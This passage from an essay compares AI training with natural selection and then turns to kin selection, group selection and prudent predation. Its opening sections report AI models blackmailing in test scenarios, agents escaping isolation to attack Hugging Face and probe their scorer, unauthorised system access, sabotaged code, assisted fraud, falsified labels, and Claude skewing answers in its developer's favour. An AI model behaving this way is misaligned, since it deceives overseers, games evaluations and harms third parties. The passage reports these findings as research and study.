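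Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

However, that reinforcement learning used tasks designed to encourage harmless behaviour, and the researchers don't claim their methods would prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it. Good test results can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. *From Personas to Intentions* describes the general danger that training may improve a model's test results without changing its underlying motives.

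Text written by other AI systems also influences a model's behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on another model's answers. They traced its confusion about dates, and its tendency to blackmail in the same contrived scenario, largely to that other model. Removing some small sets of questions from the training data did not get rid of the behaviour, but having a different model answer those questions did.

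A released model can also have a preference that its developer probably didn't want. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to users who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude may have learned this from text about itself and its maker or from some side effect of training, but the result alone doesn't show which.

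### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to complete in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research studied the records at OpenAI for six days. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and not to steal the answers.

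We would expect this from agents that want a high score, but other motives could also explain it. An agent that cares only about finishing its task may treat a passing score as the definition of finishing. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which makes little sense if each wanted only its own score. That evidence is ambiguous too, because some of those agents had little left to lose, and one researcher noted that their training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases.

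The investigators had to rely on an AI system to read most of the records, and they caught it making errors. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and Brennan and colleagues write that the observations do not establish this. Training that rewarded cheating could have produced the behaviour, but so could training that rewarded persistence, once the agents met tasks they could not solve honestly.

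Anthropic's Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. A model that does harm to complete a narrow task may be taking the task too seriously, without caring about any score.

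Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, add four cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels and coached whistleblowers. It is hard to think of one goal that would explain all four, so a patchwork of aims that vary with the situation fits them better than a single hidden purpose does. But the cases involve different models, and a collection of failures is not a random sample of what models do.

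### How well did the comparison with evolution predict these results?

CoinRun closely resembles the story of the taste for sugar, because the agent kept running to the right when that no longer led to the coin. But any account of learning from examples predicts this behavior. Someone who watched the training levels without knowing the rules could make the same mistake.

The comparison with evolution fits less well for models that seek reward. People are indifferent to inclusive fitness, so by analogy models should want various things other than the score. Yudelson and Ivanov's models instead moved towards seeking it. Developers still didn't get what they wanted, which was good code rather than high scores, but this failure differs from people's failure to pursue fitness. Unlike our ancestors, language models can read about the process that is shaping them and reason about it during training.

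The spread from cheating to other misconduct partly resembles what happened to the wolves, whose ears grew because selection favoured long legs. The Lande equation does not predict which traits go together, so researchers have to measure this. In language models, many of the links between traits probably come from human writing. Characters who cheat in stories often lie too, so a model that learns to cheat may become more like them in other ways.

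The comparison with natural selection gave no reason to expect that permission to cheat would weaken this link, or that explaining a good decision would work so much better than demonstrating one, because telling an animal about its traits doesn't change its fitness. The comparison with childhood is much more useful here. Parents know that a boy who tackles people at rugby practice isn't learning to attack strangers. They also give their children reasons, hoping these will apply to situations the family never discussed.

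Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their main prediction is about much more capable systems, and that experiments on current models are weak evidence about those systems. A model that can explain why blackmail is wrong has shown that it can apply a familiar human judgement to a new case, but it has not had to decide what to do on questions where people have no settled judgement for it to learn.

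## When can selection favour helping others at a cost to oneself?

If AI systems are becoming a population under selection, as Hendrycks argues, it matters whether selection can favour a variant that helps others at its own expense. A short argument suggests that altruists should die out, because selection favours whatever leaves more offspring and an altruist by definition leaves fewer than it could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this reasoning to vervet monkeys. A monkey that keeps quiet about a predator still benefits from the others' alarm calls and attracts less attention itself, so quiet monkeys should leave more offspring than callers.

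The argument is wrong because selection depends on how callers do on average across the whole population, not just on how a caller does compared with the quiet monkeys beside it. If callers mostly live near other callers, they receive more warnings than quiet monkeys do, and the extra warnings may help them more than calling harms them.

### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that a gene makes its carriers help one partner each. Helping costs the helper c expected offspring and gives the partner b. A carrier pays c, and receives b if its partner is also a carrier. A non-carrier pays nothing, and it too receives b if its partner is a carrier. On average, carriers are therefore ahead of non-carriers by

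b × (chance that a carrier's partner is a carrier − chance that a non-carrier's partner is a carrier) − c

The difference in brackets is the relatedness, r. The gene spreads if

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule. To apply it to full siblings, suppose that each animal has one copy of every gene, taken at random from one of its two parents, and that 10% of the population carries the helping gene. Half the time, two siblings get their copy from the same parent, so the copies match. Otherwise, the sibling has the usual 10% chance of being a carrier. So a carrier's sibling is a carrier 55% of the time (½ + ½ × 10%), and a non-carrier's sibling 5% of the time (½ × 10%). The difference is ½ however common the gene becomes.

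If a helper loses 1 and the sibling gains 3, carriers lose 1 and receive 1.65 on average, a net gain of 0.65. Non-carriers gain only 0.15, so the gene spreads. If the sibling gains only 1.5, carriers have an average net loss of 0.175 while non-carriers gain 0.075, so the gene declines.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, derived the rule from the helper's point of view, using inclusive fitness. He concluded that an animal whose behaviour depended strictly on its genes would give its life to save "more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins". He also applied the rule to birds' alarm calls. A call probably puts the caller at slightly more risk, but it greatly reduces the risk to a neighbour that hadn't noticed the predator. If the neighbour is a full sibling, selection favours calling when it lowers the neighbour's risk by more than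 twice as much as it raises the caller's. Hamilton thought it made little difference that a call may warn hundreds of birds, because the predator was unlikely to have surprised more than one of them.

The same arithmetic limits selfishness. An animal does better by taking food from a full sibling only if it can use at least half of what the sibling loses. With a half-sibling, it needs to use only a quarter.

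Animals don't have to know who their relatives are, since in many species those nearby usually are relatives. Relatedness can also arise without family ties. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) mention microbes that pass genes to their neighbours, and "green-beard" genes, which would give their carriers a recognisable mark and make them help others that have it. In practice, family is the most common source of relatedness. The prediction that organisms direct costly help towards relatives has held up well in microbes, insects and vertebrates.

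### Reciprocity, punishment and policing

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals can also evolve to help one another if they return favours. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton analysed this in 1981 with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both help than if neither does, but each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

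Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and that after every round there is a 90% chance of another. Two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 a round for an average of ten rounds, or 20 in all. A player that never helps gets 3 from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. If w is the chance of another round, tit-for-tat does better than never helping, against a tit-for-tat partner, when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b. This simplifies to

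wb > c

which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. But a single tit-for-tat player in a population of non-helpers loses 1 to every partner and never gets it back. Reciprocity can spread only once reciprocators meet one another often enough.

Okasha (2013) points out in *Notes to Biological Altruism* that reciprocal altruism may not require a good memory for faces if each animal deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime.

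Each favour in this game, taken alone, lowers the helper's fitness, but the habit of returning favours raises it over a lifetime. Reciprocators are therefore not altruists in the sense used here. Some biologists would still call them altruists, because a tit-for-tat player never does better than its partner. Against a non-helper, for example, it ends up with −1 and the non-helper with 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* notes that some writers require an altruist to suffer a net loss, while others require only that it does worse than those it helps.

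Punishment works by making it harmful to refuse. Suppose helping reduces an animal's fitness by 1, while refusing carries an even chance of a punishment that reduces it by 3. Refusing then loses 1.5 on average, so the animal does better by helping. An animal that helps for this reason isn't an altruist either. The punisher may be one if punishing reduces its own fitness and benefits the whole group, unless others later treat it well enough to make up for the loss.

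Experiments have seemed to show that people will punish others at their own expense. Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, objects that participants could only punish or do nothing, so even their mistakes counted as altruistic punishment.

Honeybee workers police one another's reproduction. Workers sometimes lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and other workers destroy these eggs. Hamilton's rule can explain this, but the calculation depends on the unusual way bees inherit genes. A male has no father and only one set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. The relatedness between workers is therefore ¾ if they have the same father and ¼ if they don't. Because a male gets all his genes from his mother, a worker's relatedness to him is half her relatedness to his mother.

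| Male that the hive could raise | A worker's relatedness to him |
|---|---|
| Her own son | ½ |
| A full sister's son | ⅜ |
| The queen's son (her brother) | ¼ |
| A half-sister's son | ⅛ |

If the queen mates with ten males, and each fathers a tenth of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is only 0.15. She passes on more of her genes if the hive raises the queen's sons instead, so selection can favour workers that eat one another's eggs, which is called policing. If the queen mates only once, the average is 0.375, and a worker passes on more of her genes by leaving her sisters' eggs alone. If the queen mates twice, a worker is equally related to the queen's sons and to other workers' sons. *A misguided attack on kin selection* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), part of the debate described below, cites policing as a finding that would have been completely unexpected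 without kin selection theory.

A worker gives up very little by eating another worker's egg. A worker that never lays also gives up little if the others would have eaten her eggs, so her restraint resembles obedience under threat. But she has also spent her life raising the queen's young instead of leaving to breed on her own. If she could have bred successfully elsewhere, her behaviour over her lifetime is altruistic.

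### Two groups of ten

The Price equation, the accounting identity from which Frank derived his general formula, makes it possible to separate what happens within groups from what happens between them. For the share of altruists in a population, it reads

average fitness × change in share = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

The between-group term measures how a group's average fitness varies with its share of altruists. The within-group term compares the fitness of altruists with that of others in the same group. The equation assumes that offspring inherit the trait exactly.

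In this example, one group of ten has 8 altruists and another has 2. A selfish member leaves 10 offspring plus 5 times the altruists' share of its group. An altruist leaves one fewer than a selfish member of the same group.

| | Altruists before | Altruists' offspring | Selfish members' offspring | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 × 13 = 104 | 2 × 14 = 28 | 104 of 132 (78.8%) |
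| Second group | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 × 10 = 20 | 8 × 11 = 88 | 20 of 108 (18.5%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | 124 | 116 | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

The altruists' share falls in both groups but rises in the whole population, because the group with more altruists leaves more offspring. Each altruist still makes a real sacrifice, since if it turned selfish it would save 1 and lose only 0.5, because the altruists' share of its group would fall by a tenth.

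If the groups start with 6 and 4 altruists instead, the first leaves 124 offspring and the second 116. The altruists' share drops from 60% to 58.1% in the first group and from 40% to 37.9% in the second. This time it also drops overall, from 50% to 48.3%, because the altruists are distributed differently between the groups. The costs and benefits of altruism are the same as before.

The Price equation shows why this matters. A group made up entirely of altruists would have an average fitness 4 higher than a group with none: 5 from the help, minus the cost of 1. Within a group, altruists are 1 behind. So the right-hand side of the equation is

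4 × variance between groups − 1 × variance within groups

With 8 and 2 altruists, the variance is 0.09 between groups and 0.16 within them. Four times the first minus the second is 0.20, and dividing by the average fitness of 12 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points. With 6 and 4, the variances are 0.01 and 0.24, so the same calculation gives −0.20 and the altruists' share falls by 1.7 points. Altruists gain whenever more than a fifth of the total variance lies between groups. That proportion is 36% with 8 and 2 altruists, 16% with 7 and 3, and 4% with 6 and 4, so altruists gain only in the first case.

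Grouping by chance alone would not be enough for selection to favour helping others at a cost to oneself. When groups of ten form at random in a large population, about 10% of the genetic variation lies between groups, compared with about 55% if each group is a family of full siblings.

The altruists' gain doesn't last if the groups never mix. If both groups keep growing by the same rules, the altruists' share of the whole population rises for eight generations, to about 59%. By then the first group makes up more than four-fifths of the population, and the altruists' share within it is falling, so their overall share starts to fall too and eventually approaches zero. Altruism persists only if the population forms new groups from time to time in a way that brings altruists together again. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) cites simulations in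 which selection between groups remained a significant force even when groups lasted 10 or 15 generations before mixing.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* provides a real example. It uses up the oxygen in still liquid except near the surface. Some mutants produce a polymer that holds cells together in a floating mat, where they can all get oxygen. Cells that don't make the polymer save energy and multiply faster within the mat, but the mat sinks if it has too many of them. According to Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection*, mats with enough polymer-makers survive, grow and split into daughter mats.

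### When neighbours compete

In the two-group example, the first group produced 132 offspring and the second produced 108. Now suppose that each group has room for exactly ten adults and nobody moves away. The surplus young die, so both groups contribute equally to the next generation. The altruists' overall share is then the average of 78.8% and 18.5%, or 48.7%. Altruism no longer spreads, because the more successful group has no room for its extra offspring.

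Hamilton expected the most generous behaviour in species whose members stay near their birthplace, since their neighbours would be relatives. But those relatives also compete with one another for space and food. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how the two effects balance.

His model has many patches, each with room for N breeding females. An altruist pays c and produces a total benefit of b, which all the females on her patch share, including herself. Each offspring stays on the patch with probability s or leaves for a distant one. The young then compete for the N places on each patch. In the simplest version, which has no sexual reproduction, the effect on the altruist's inclusive fitness is

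−c + bR − s²(b − c)R

where R is her average relatedness to the young born on her patch, including her own. The first two terms are Hamilton's rule. The last is the effect of crowding. Helping creates b − c extra young, and a fraction s of them stay. Each of these takes a place from another competitor, which was itself born on the patch with probability s and is then a relative.

Suppose a patch has 5 females, 90% of the young stay, and helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. R is then about 0.57. Without crowding, helping would raise inclusive fitness by 0.70 (−1 + 1.70). Crowding reduces this by 0.92, leaving a net loss of 0.22.

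If fewer young stay, there is less crowding, but R is lower too. Taylor showed that the two effects cancel exactly at every rate of movement, leaving the condition

b/N > c

Selection favours help only when the helper's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost. This is why we can't infer altruism from the fact that neighbours are related. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured against local competitors, since an animal gains nothing by helping a cousin at the expense of other equally close cousins.

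The cancellation depends on when the help is given and on the number of places being fixed. Suppose the young help one another just before they disperse, and each of the 5 mothers has 10 young. The condition for helping to spread is still b/N > c, where N is the number of mothers, but 50 young now share the benefit. Help that costs the helper 1 and produces a total benefit of 6 can spread, because 6/5 is greater than 1, even though the helper gets back only 6/50, or 0.12. In later models, helping can also evolve if a successful local population can grow for a while instead of filling a fixed number of places.

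### Do kin selection and group selection differ?

In the 1960s, most biologists rejected group selection. George Williams, arguing against the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, accepted that selection between groups was possible but thought it was nearly always too weak to matter. Explanations based on helping relatives or returning favours also seemed to make group selection unnecessary.

David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson want to reverse that verdict, arguing that the supposed alternatives all involve groups. A family is a group, and so is a pair of tit-for-tat players. Altruists do worse than selfish members of their own family, and spread only because families with more altruists leave more offspring. Hamilton himself came to this view in the 1970s after reading George Price's work. For Wilson and Wilson, kinship matters because it increases the variation between groups.

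The two-group example supports them to the extent that Hamilton's rule gives the same answer as the split into groups. The cost is 1 and the total benefit, b, is 5. If we count each altruist among those it helps, relatedness, r, is the share of variation that lies between groups. With 8 altruists in one group and 2 in the other, rb is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the cost, so altruism spreads. With 6 and 4, rb is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so it declines. Birch and Okasha show that this agreement is general, because both methods divide up the same covariance between fitness and genes. They report that most social evolution researchers seem to regard the two methods as equivalent.

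Both methods predict the same change but can attribute it to different causes. Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a "fleet herd of deer". Imagine two herds of ten, with 8 fast deer in one and 2 in the other. Fast deer leave 12 offspring and slow deer leave 10 in either herd. The Price equation attributes 36% of the resulting change to differences between herds, although no deer's speed affects any other deer. Hamilton's approach attributes all of it to the effect of speed on the deer's own offspring, which is surely the better description. The choice of method therefore matters if we want to know why a trait spread.

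Hamilton's approach also works when there are no separate groups, as when each animal interacts with its nearest neighbours and the neighbourhoods overlap. Its supporters add that it is easier to test and to connect to particular species. The group approach makes conflict within a group easier to see, which helps in the case of the bacterial mats.

Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, objects mainly to using group selection to explain human societies. Natural selection requires things that make many copies of themselves with random errors. The Roman Empire conquered its neighbours, but it didn't split into hundreds of small Roman Empires that varied at random and competed. People also partly planned its institutions. Pinker thinks calling Rome's expansion group selection adds nothing to ordinary history.

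Pinker also proposes a test. If selection had shaped people to sacrifice themselves for their group, they should do so spontaneously and without compensation, just as they enjoy sweet things. If it shaped them to benefit themselves and their relatives, predictable self-sacrifice should occur only when others force or manipulate them, for example by conscription. This is a fair test of inborn self-sacrifice, but it doesn't apply to cultural practices. As Pinker accepts, a society good at coercing its members might expand at the expense of others without any genetic change.

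Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew, in the same online debate as Tooby, reply that we often need to think about what a whole group does. Hundreds of genes affect the human pelvis, and we understand its shape by asking how it helps a person walk. Similarly, the cooling system of a termite mound makes sense only as a benefit to the colony, even though members of insect colonies also have conflicting interests.

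The sharpest dispute began when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) wrote in *The evolution of eusociality* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Eusocial species, such as ants and honeybees, have workers that breed little or not at all. A reply signed by 137 researchers accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence.

Birch and Okasha found that the two sides meant different things by the rule. Suppose that siblings can help each other at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.5, and that each gets an extra 0.4 if both help, because two can finish a job that one can't. If we put 1 and 1.5 into the rule, it predicts that helping will decline, since ½ × 1.5 is less than 1. But carriers of the helping gene are ahead of non-carriers by −0.05 + 0.2p, where p is the gene's share of the population, so helping declines when fewer than 25% have the gene and spreads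 when more do. Nowak and colleagues criticised this version of the rule, and they were right that it fails when benefits don't simply add together.

Their opponents meant a version in which b and c are average effects, calculated for the current population. That version is always correct, but its b and c change as the gene spreads, so it may not predict what will happen later. A correlation between having helpful partners and leaving more offspring may also have a cause other than the partners' help. Most researchers in the field use another version, which is an approximation that works when selection is weak.

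The dispute was also about insects. Because of how ants, bees and wasps inherit their genes, full sisters have a relatedness of ¾, and biologists once thought this explained why so many of these species have sterile workers. But termites also have workers without this form of inheritance, and researchers later found eusocial shrimps, beetles and mole rats without it. And none of the about 70,000 known species of parasitic wasps and their relatives is eusocial, although they all have it. Nowak and colleagues think the decisive factor is a defensible nest with food nearby, and that close relatedness is a result of eusociality rather than its cause.

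Nowak and colleagues make a good case that high relatedness isn't enough for selection to favour helping. But this does little to undermine Hamilton's rule, which also depends on costs and benefits. A safe nest near food can raise the benefit of staying to help and the cost of leaving, so biologists applying the rule have to measure its effects too. Nowak and colleagues complain, with some justification, that researchers often measure only relatedness and look for correlations.

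Much of the mathematical dispute has since become less important. Tooby, who dislikes the term "group selection", guesses that nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the two approaches are consistent descriptions of the same process. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, suggests that the argument has lasted so long because it is several arguments whose participants define "group" differently. His own experiment with wasps tested group selection only under some of these definitions.

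How often selection between groups outweighs selection within them is still a factual question. Tooby writes that nobody has established a clear case of a human genetic trait that selection opposes within groups but favours between them. Wilson and Wilson offer lions as an example in another mammal. Some lionesses lead the defence of the pride's territory while others hang back, and a long field study found no private benefit for the leaders. Researchers who prefer to speak of kin selection would ask how closely the lionesses are related. Wilson and Wilson agree that relatedness may matter, because it would make prides differ more from one another.

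## Do predators hold back to spare their prey?

A fox that spares a rabbit gives up a meal, and any fox nearby can eat the young that the rabbit may later have. Because the fox bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with its rivals, *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock-Paper-Scissors Community* treats restrained use of a shared resource as a form of altruism. By the reasoning of the previous section, selection can favour it only if the benefit goes mainly to others that carry the same genes. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether that ever happens among predators.

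### Wynne-Edwards and the number of eggs

In 1959 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals keep their numbers at a level that protects their food supply. He thought they compete for territory or social rank instead of directly for food. There are only so many territories, and animals without one don't breed, so the population stops growing before the food runs out. In his 1962 book, *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*, he argued that selection could favour such customs because they benefit the group. He also suggested that animals use displays to sense how crowded they are, and breed less when there are too many. Nobody has clearly demonstrated that displays have this effect.

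The ornithologist David Lack had a different explanation for small families. Suppose a bird can lay up to eight eggs. If it lays four, an average of three chicks survive. If it lays six, each chick gets less food and only 60% survive, but the average rises to 3.6 chicks. If it lays eight, only 40% survive, and the average falls to 3.2. Selection will favour birds that lay six, and a naturalist who knows they could lay eight may think they are holding back for the sake of the flock. The best number also depends on the parent's chances of breeding again, because a bird worn out by one large brood may not live to raise another.

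George Williams extended this kind of explanation in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that the known cases of apparent restraint closely matched what was best for the individual parent. A bird that fails to win a territory, for example, may do better to wait a year than to hatch chicks where there is no food for them.

An animal may take less than it seems able to for different reasons, and writers have used "restraint" for all of them. In principle, we could tell these reasons apart by making the animal take more.

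| Why the animal takes less | What would happen if it took more |
|---|---|
| Individual optimum | It would leave fewer surviving young |
| Physical limit | It couldn't, or it would need a bigger, costlier body |
| Costly restraint | It would leave more surviving young, and its neighbours would leave fewer |

Lack's birds behave in the way that maximizes their own reproductive success. A fox that catches only one rabbit a day because it can't run any faster is physically limited. Restraint requires the same special conditions as altruism only when it reduces the animal's own reproductive success, and Wynne-Edwards's critics denied that those conditions were common.

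### Foxes and rabbits

Suppose some foxes in a valley have fewer cubs than they could, which leaves more rabbits alive. The others have as many cubs as they can, and these cubs eat the extra rabbits. In the next generation, a larger share of the foxes come from unrestrained parents. This continues until the rabbits are gone, and nothing in the process favours the foxes whose restraint would have prevented it.

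The argument changes if the foxes live in many separate valleys. Foxes in valleys full of restrained foxes keep their rabbits and can colonize valleys where other foxes have starved. Restraint can evolve this way mathematically, but only with rather special numbers. In one simulation, altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, and a group made up entirely of altruists was twice as fit as a group with none. Each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20% of those that died. Altruists and selfish individuals then persisted side by side. Selfishness took over completely when groups had 50 members instead, or when altruism reduced fitness by 6%. It took over or nearly did so when the benefit was half as large.

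A rough calculation with Hamilton's rule gives the same pattern. If groups form at random, the share of genetic variation between them is one divided by the group size, so it is 4% for groups of 25 and 2% for groups of 50. The benefit here is about 1, because altruists double the fitness of their group. Altruism should therefore spread if it reduces an altruist's own fitness by less than 4% in the smaller groups or less than 2% in the larger ones. Halving the benefit lowers the limit for the smaller groups to 2%.

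A vixen that raised four cubs when she could have raised five would have 20% fewer offspring. On the same figures, selection would favor this restraint only if she shared her rabbits with no more than three or four other foxes.

Agner Fog, who began simulating group selection in the 1980s, tested many more arrangements in *Simulation of group selection models* (2026). He varied the settings of each model to find out where altruism wins, where selfishness wins and where both persist. The conditions for altruism were very restrictive. He thinks that eusocial insects, some parasites and a few other species meet them, but that humans and most other animals that live in groups probably never did. *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations* describes one of the models, which deals directly with restraint in feeding. A few mice colonise each haystack in a field, and their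 descendants live there until the end of the season. Altruists limit what they eat, so their haystacks produce more mice. Then the haystacks disappear, and all the mice mix before the next season.

These results are good evidence that group selection is usually weak when groups are large or exchange many members. But in models like these, the programmer decides how much a group gains from its altruists. If greedy predators destroy their own food supply, the group's gain from restraint depends on how predators and prey interact, and it could be very large.

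### What animals do to rivals, cubs and hens

Some animals kill healthy young in their own group, which we wouldn't expect if animals generally acted for the group's good. When new males take over a pride of lions, they often kill cubs that the previous males fathered. The mothers then become fertile again sooner, and the new males father the next litters. Male langurs, a kind of Asian monkey, also kill infants after taking over a group. A supporter of Wynne-Edwards could reply that infanticide keeps numbers down, but males that wanted only to limit the population would have no reason to concentrate on other males' offspring and then father more of their own. Michael Wade's laboratory beetles, which the next section describes, also kept their groups small by eating one another's young.

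Predators sometimes kill far more than they can eat. A fox in a henhouse may kill most of the hens and carry off one. It clearly has no urge to stop once it has enough. This is weaker evidence than infanticide, though, because wild prey can usually run or fly away. A fox that catches few rabbits over a year could still kill every hen it finds in one night.

Critics of group selection have also pointed out that predators do wipe out their prey and then starve. How often this happens in the wild is disputed. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, write that ecologists who report such booms and busts in a closely linked predator and prey usually present them as curiosities. If these cases really are unusual, we need to explain why most predators don't destroy their food, even though selection seems to favour eating as much as possible.

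### Slobodkin's puzzle

In 1960, the American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin suggested that predators had evolved to be prudent, meaning that they feed fast enough to sustain their own population but not so fast that their prey collapses. He had noticed that the share of energy passing from one level of a wild food chain to the next was close to the highest yield that people could get by harvesting small grazing animals in a laboratory, so wild predators seemed to take about as much as a sensible farmer would.

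In 1973, John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin rejected the idea that predators hold back to spare their prey because they thought it required group selection, which they considered unlikely. An encyclopedia of ecology made much the same criticism more than 30 years later. Each side has also suggested that sympathies biased the other, though this does not help settle what predators do. Critics say that the early group selectionists wanted nature to be harmonious. Rossberg, in *Animals have evolved to avoid overexploiting their resources*, wonders whether anti-communist feeling during the Cold War made biologists hostile to explanations based on groups.

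The puzzle itself did not go away. Consider how many young a predator would have in its lifetime if prey were as plentiful as they can be and it had no competitors. This is called its basic reproduction number. If it is below 1, the predators die out. If it is too high, they multiply until they have eaten nearly all the prey, then starve, and the two populations swing up and down. In the standard model of one predator and one prey, the swings begin when the predator's attack rate, a measure of how efficiently it finds and catches prey, exceeds the lowest rate on which it can survive by a factor of

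1 + 1/τ

where τ is the share of its time that it spends dealing with prey it has caught instead of searching for more. If that share is a tenth, the safe range covers a factor of 11. Beyond it, the lowest point of each swing falls exponentially as the attack rate rises, and a real prey population soon reaches zero.

Animals hunt, hide and defend themselves in so many ways that Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg would expect attack rates to vary by much more than a factor of 100 if nothing adjusted them. So many species would be unlikely to fall within the safe range by chance.

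Some biologists think that the prey keep up by evolving faster. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, but a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection should act more strongly on rabbits. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (2024) models this effect together with an opposing one. Prey usually far outnumber their predators, so each rabbit may seldom meet a fox, whereas every fox has to catch rabbits. In the models, this easily made selection stronger on the predators. Studies that compare food webs with family trees of species also suggest that prey evolve more slowly than predators in the traits that determine who eats whom.

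Others think that physics and physiology set attack rates. Some such limits must exist, since a fox can run only so fast, but there is no particular reason why a fox's top speed should be low enough for rabbits to survive.

### When greedy predators run out of neighbours

Restraint can evolve in a model if predators and prey live in many places and each place can lose its prey without affecting the others. Suppose a prudent colony of predators lasts ten years and founds one new colony a year, while a greedy colony founds two a year but exhausts its prey in three years. The prudent colony founds ten colonies over its lifetime and the greedy one six, so restraint spreads.

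Now suppose predators travel so freely that a greedy newcomer reaches the average prudent colony after four years, and its descendants take over. By then the prudent colony has founded only four others, so greed spreads. Prudence has the same advantages and disadvantages within a colony in both cases, so the different outcome comes from how far and how often predators move.

Several computer models have produced restraint in this way. *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"* (Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues, 2008) reviews work in which variants that overexploited their prey died out locally. A greedy predator and its young may each have more offspring than their neighbours, but later descendants inherit the depleted surroundings along with the genes, and they run out of food. Counting one generation's offspring therefore wrongly predicts that greed will spread.

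Goodnight and colleagues conclude that neither kin selection nor group selection can describe this process. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg take the more usual view that the two methods are equivalent. But they agree about what the models do, and they think these models undermine the old objection that prudence can hardly evolve because it requires group selection.

When the models include only one predator species and one prey species, restraint evolves through a long series of local booms and collapses. If such collapses are rare in nature, this process can't be the main reason predators and prey coexist.

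### A virus with two strategies

In 2006 Kerr and colleagues reported an experiment on the effect of movement, using a virus called T4 and the bacterium it kills, *Escherichia coli*. They kept both in a large network of small populations. Rapacious strains of the virus displaced prudent strains when the two shared the same bacteria, but prudent strains produced more virus when they had the bacteria to themselves. Prudent strains came to dominate when the researchers moved viruses only within a restricted area, while rapacious strains evolved when viruses could travel anywhere in the network.

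A follow-up, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, traced the rapacious strategy to mutations in a single place in the virus's genome. The mutants enter and leave bacteria quickly, so they outcompete the other viruses but soon run out of bacteria to infect. These mutations alone could explain why the better competitors were less productive.

This is costly restraint as the table defines it. A prudent virus in a shared population would leave more copies if it behaved like its rivals, but the others there would do worse. The experiment varied only the pattern of movement, so it is unusually direct evidence that this pattern can decide the result.

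Many models of disease lead to a similar conclusion. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2016), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, report a consensus that parasites should evolve to do less harm where movement is restricted. When a harmful strain spreads quickly, most of the hosts it infects soon have only infected neighbours, while a milder strain still has healthy hosts within reach. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that, among viruses that infect bacteria, slower strains have a long-run advantage because they let the bacteria become numerous before using them up.

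However, a prudent virus doesn't necessarily do less harm to each host. Bashey (2007) points out that the viruses in Kerr's experiment showed restraint by infecting fewer hosts, not by exploiting each host more sparingly. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* (Leggett, Wild and colleagues, 2017) reports that strains of another virus showed one kind of restraint without the other. Some strains killed bacteria in about 29 minutes, and others took about 37. The fast killers did better when several viruses infected the same cell, but they spread less well to new cells.

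Leggett and colleagues set up 24 networks of 12 small cultures each and let virus strains compete in them for about 20 generations. Where bacteria were scarcest, fast-killing strains won, whether or not the viruses in each culture were closely related. Slower-killing strains won where bacteria were less scarce and each culture had begun with a single strain. A shortage of hosts therefore favoured viruses that spread less, as the theory predicts, but these viruses also killed fastest. In the starting strains, fast killing already went with less spreading, so selection could not have produced a virus that both spread less and killed slowly. Selection for restraint in one trait may therefore reduce restraint in another.

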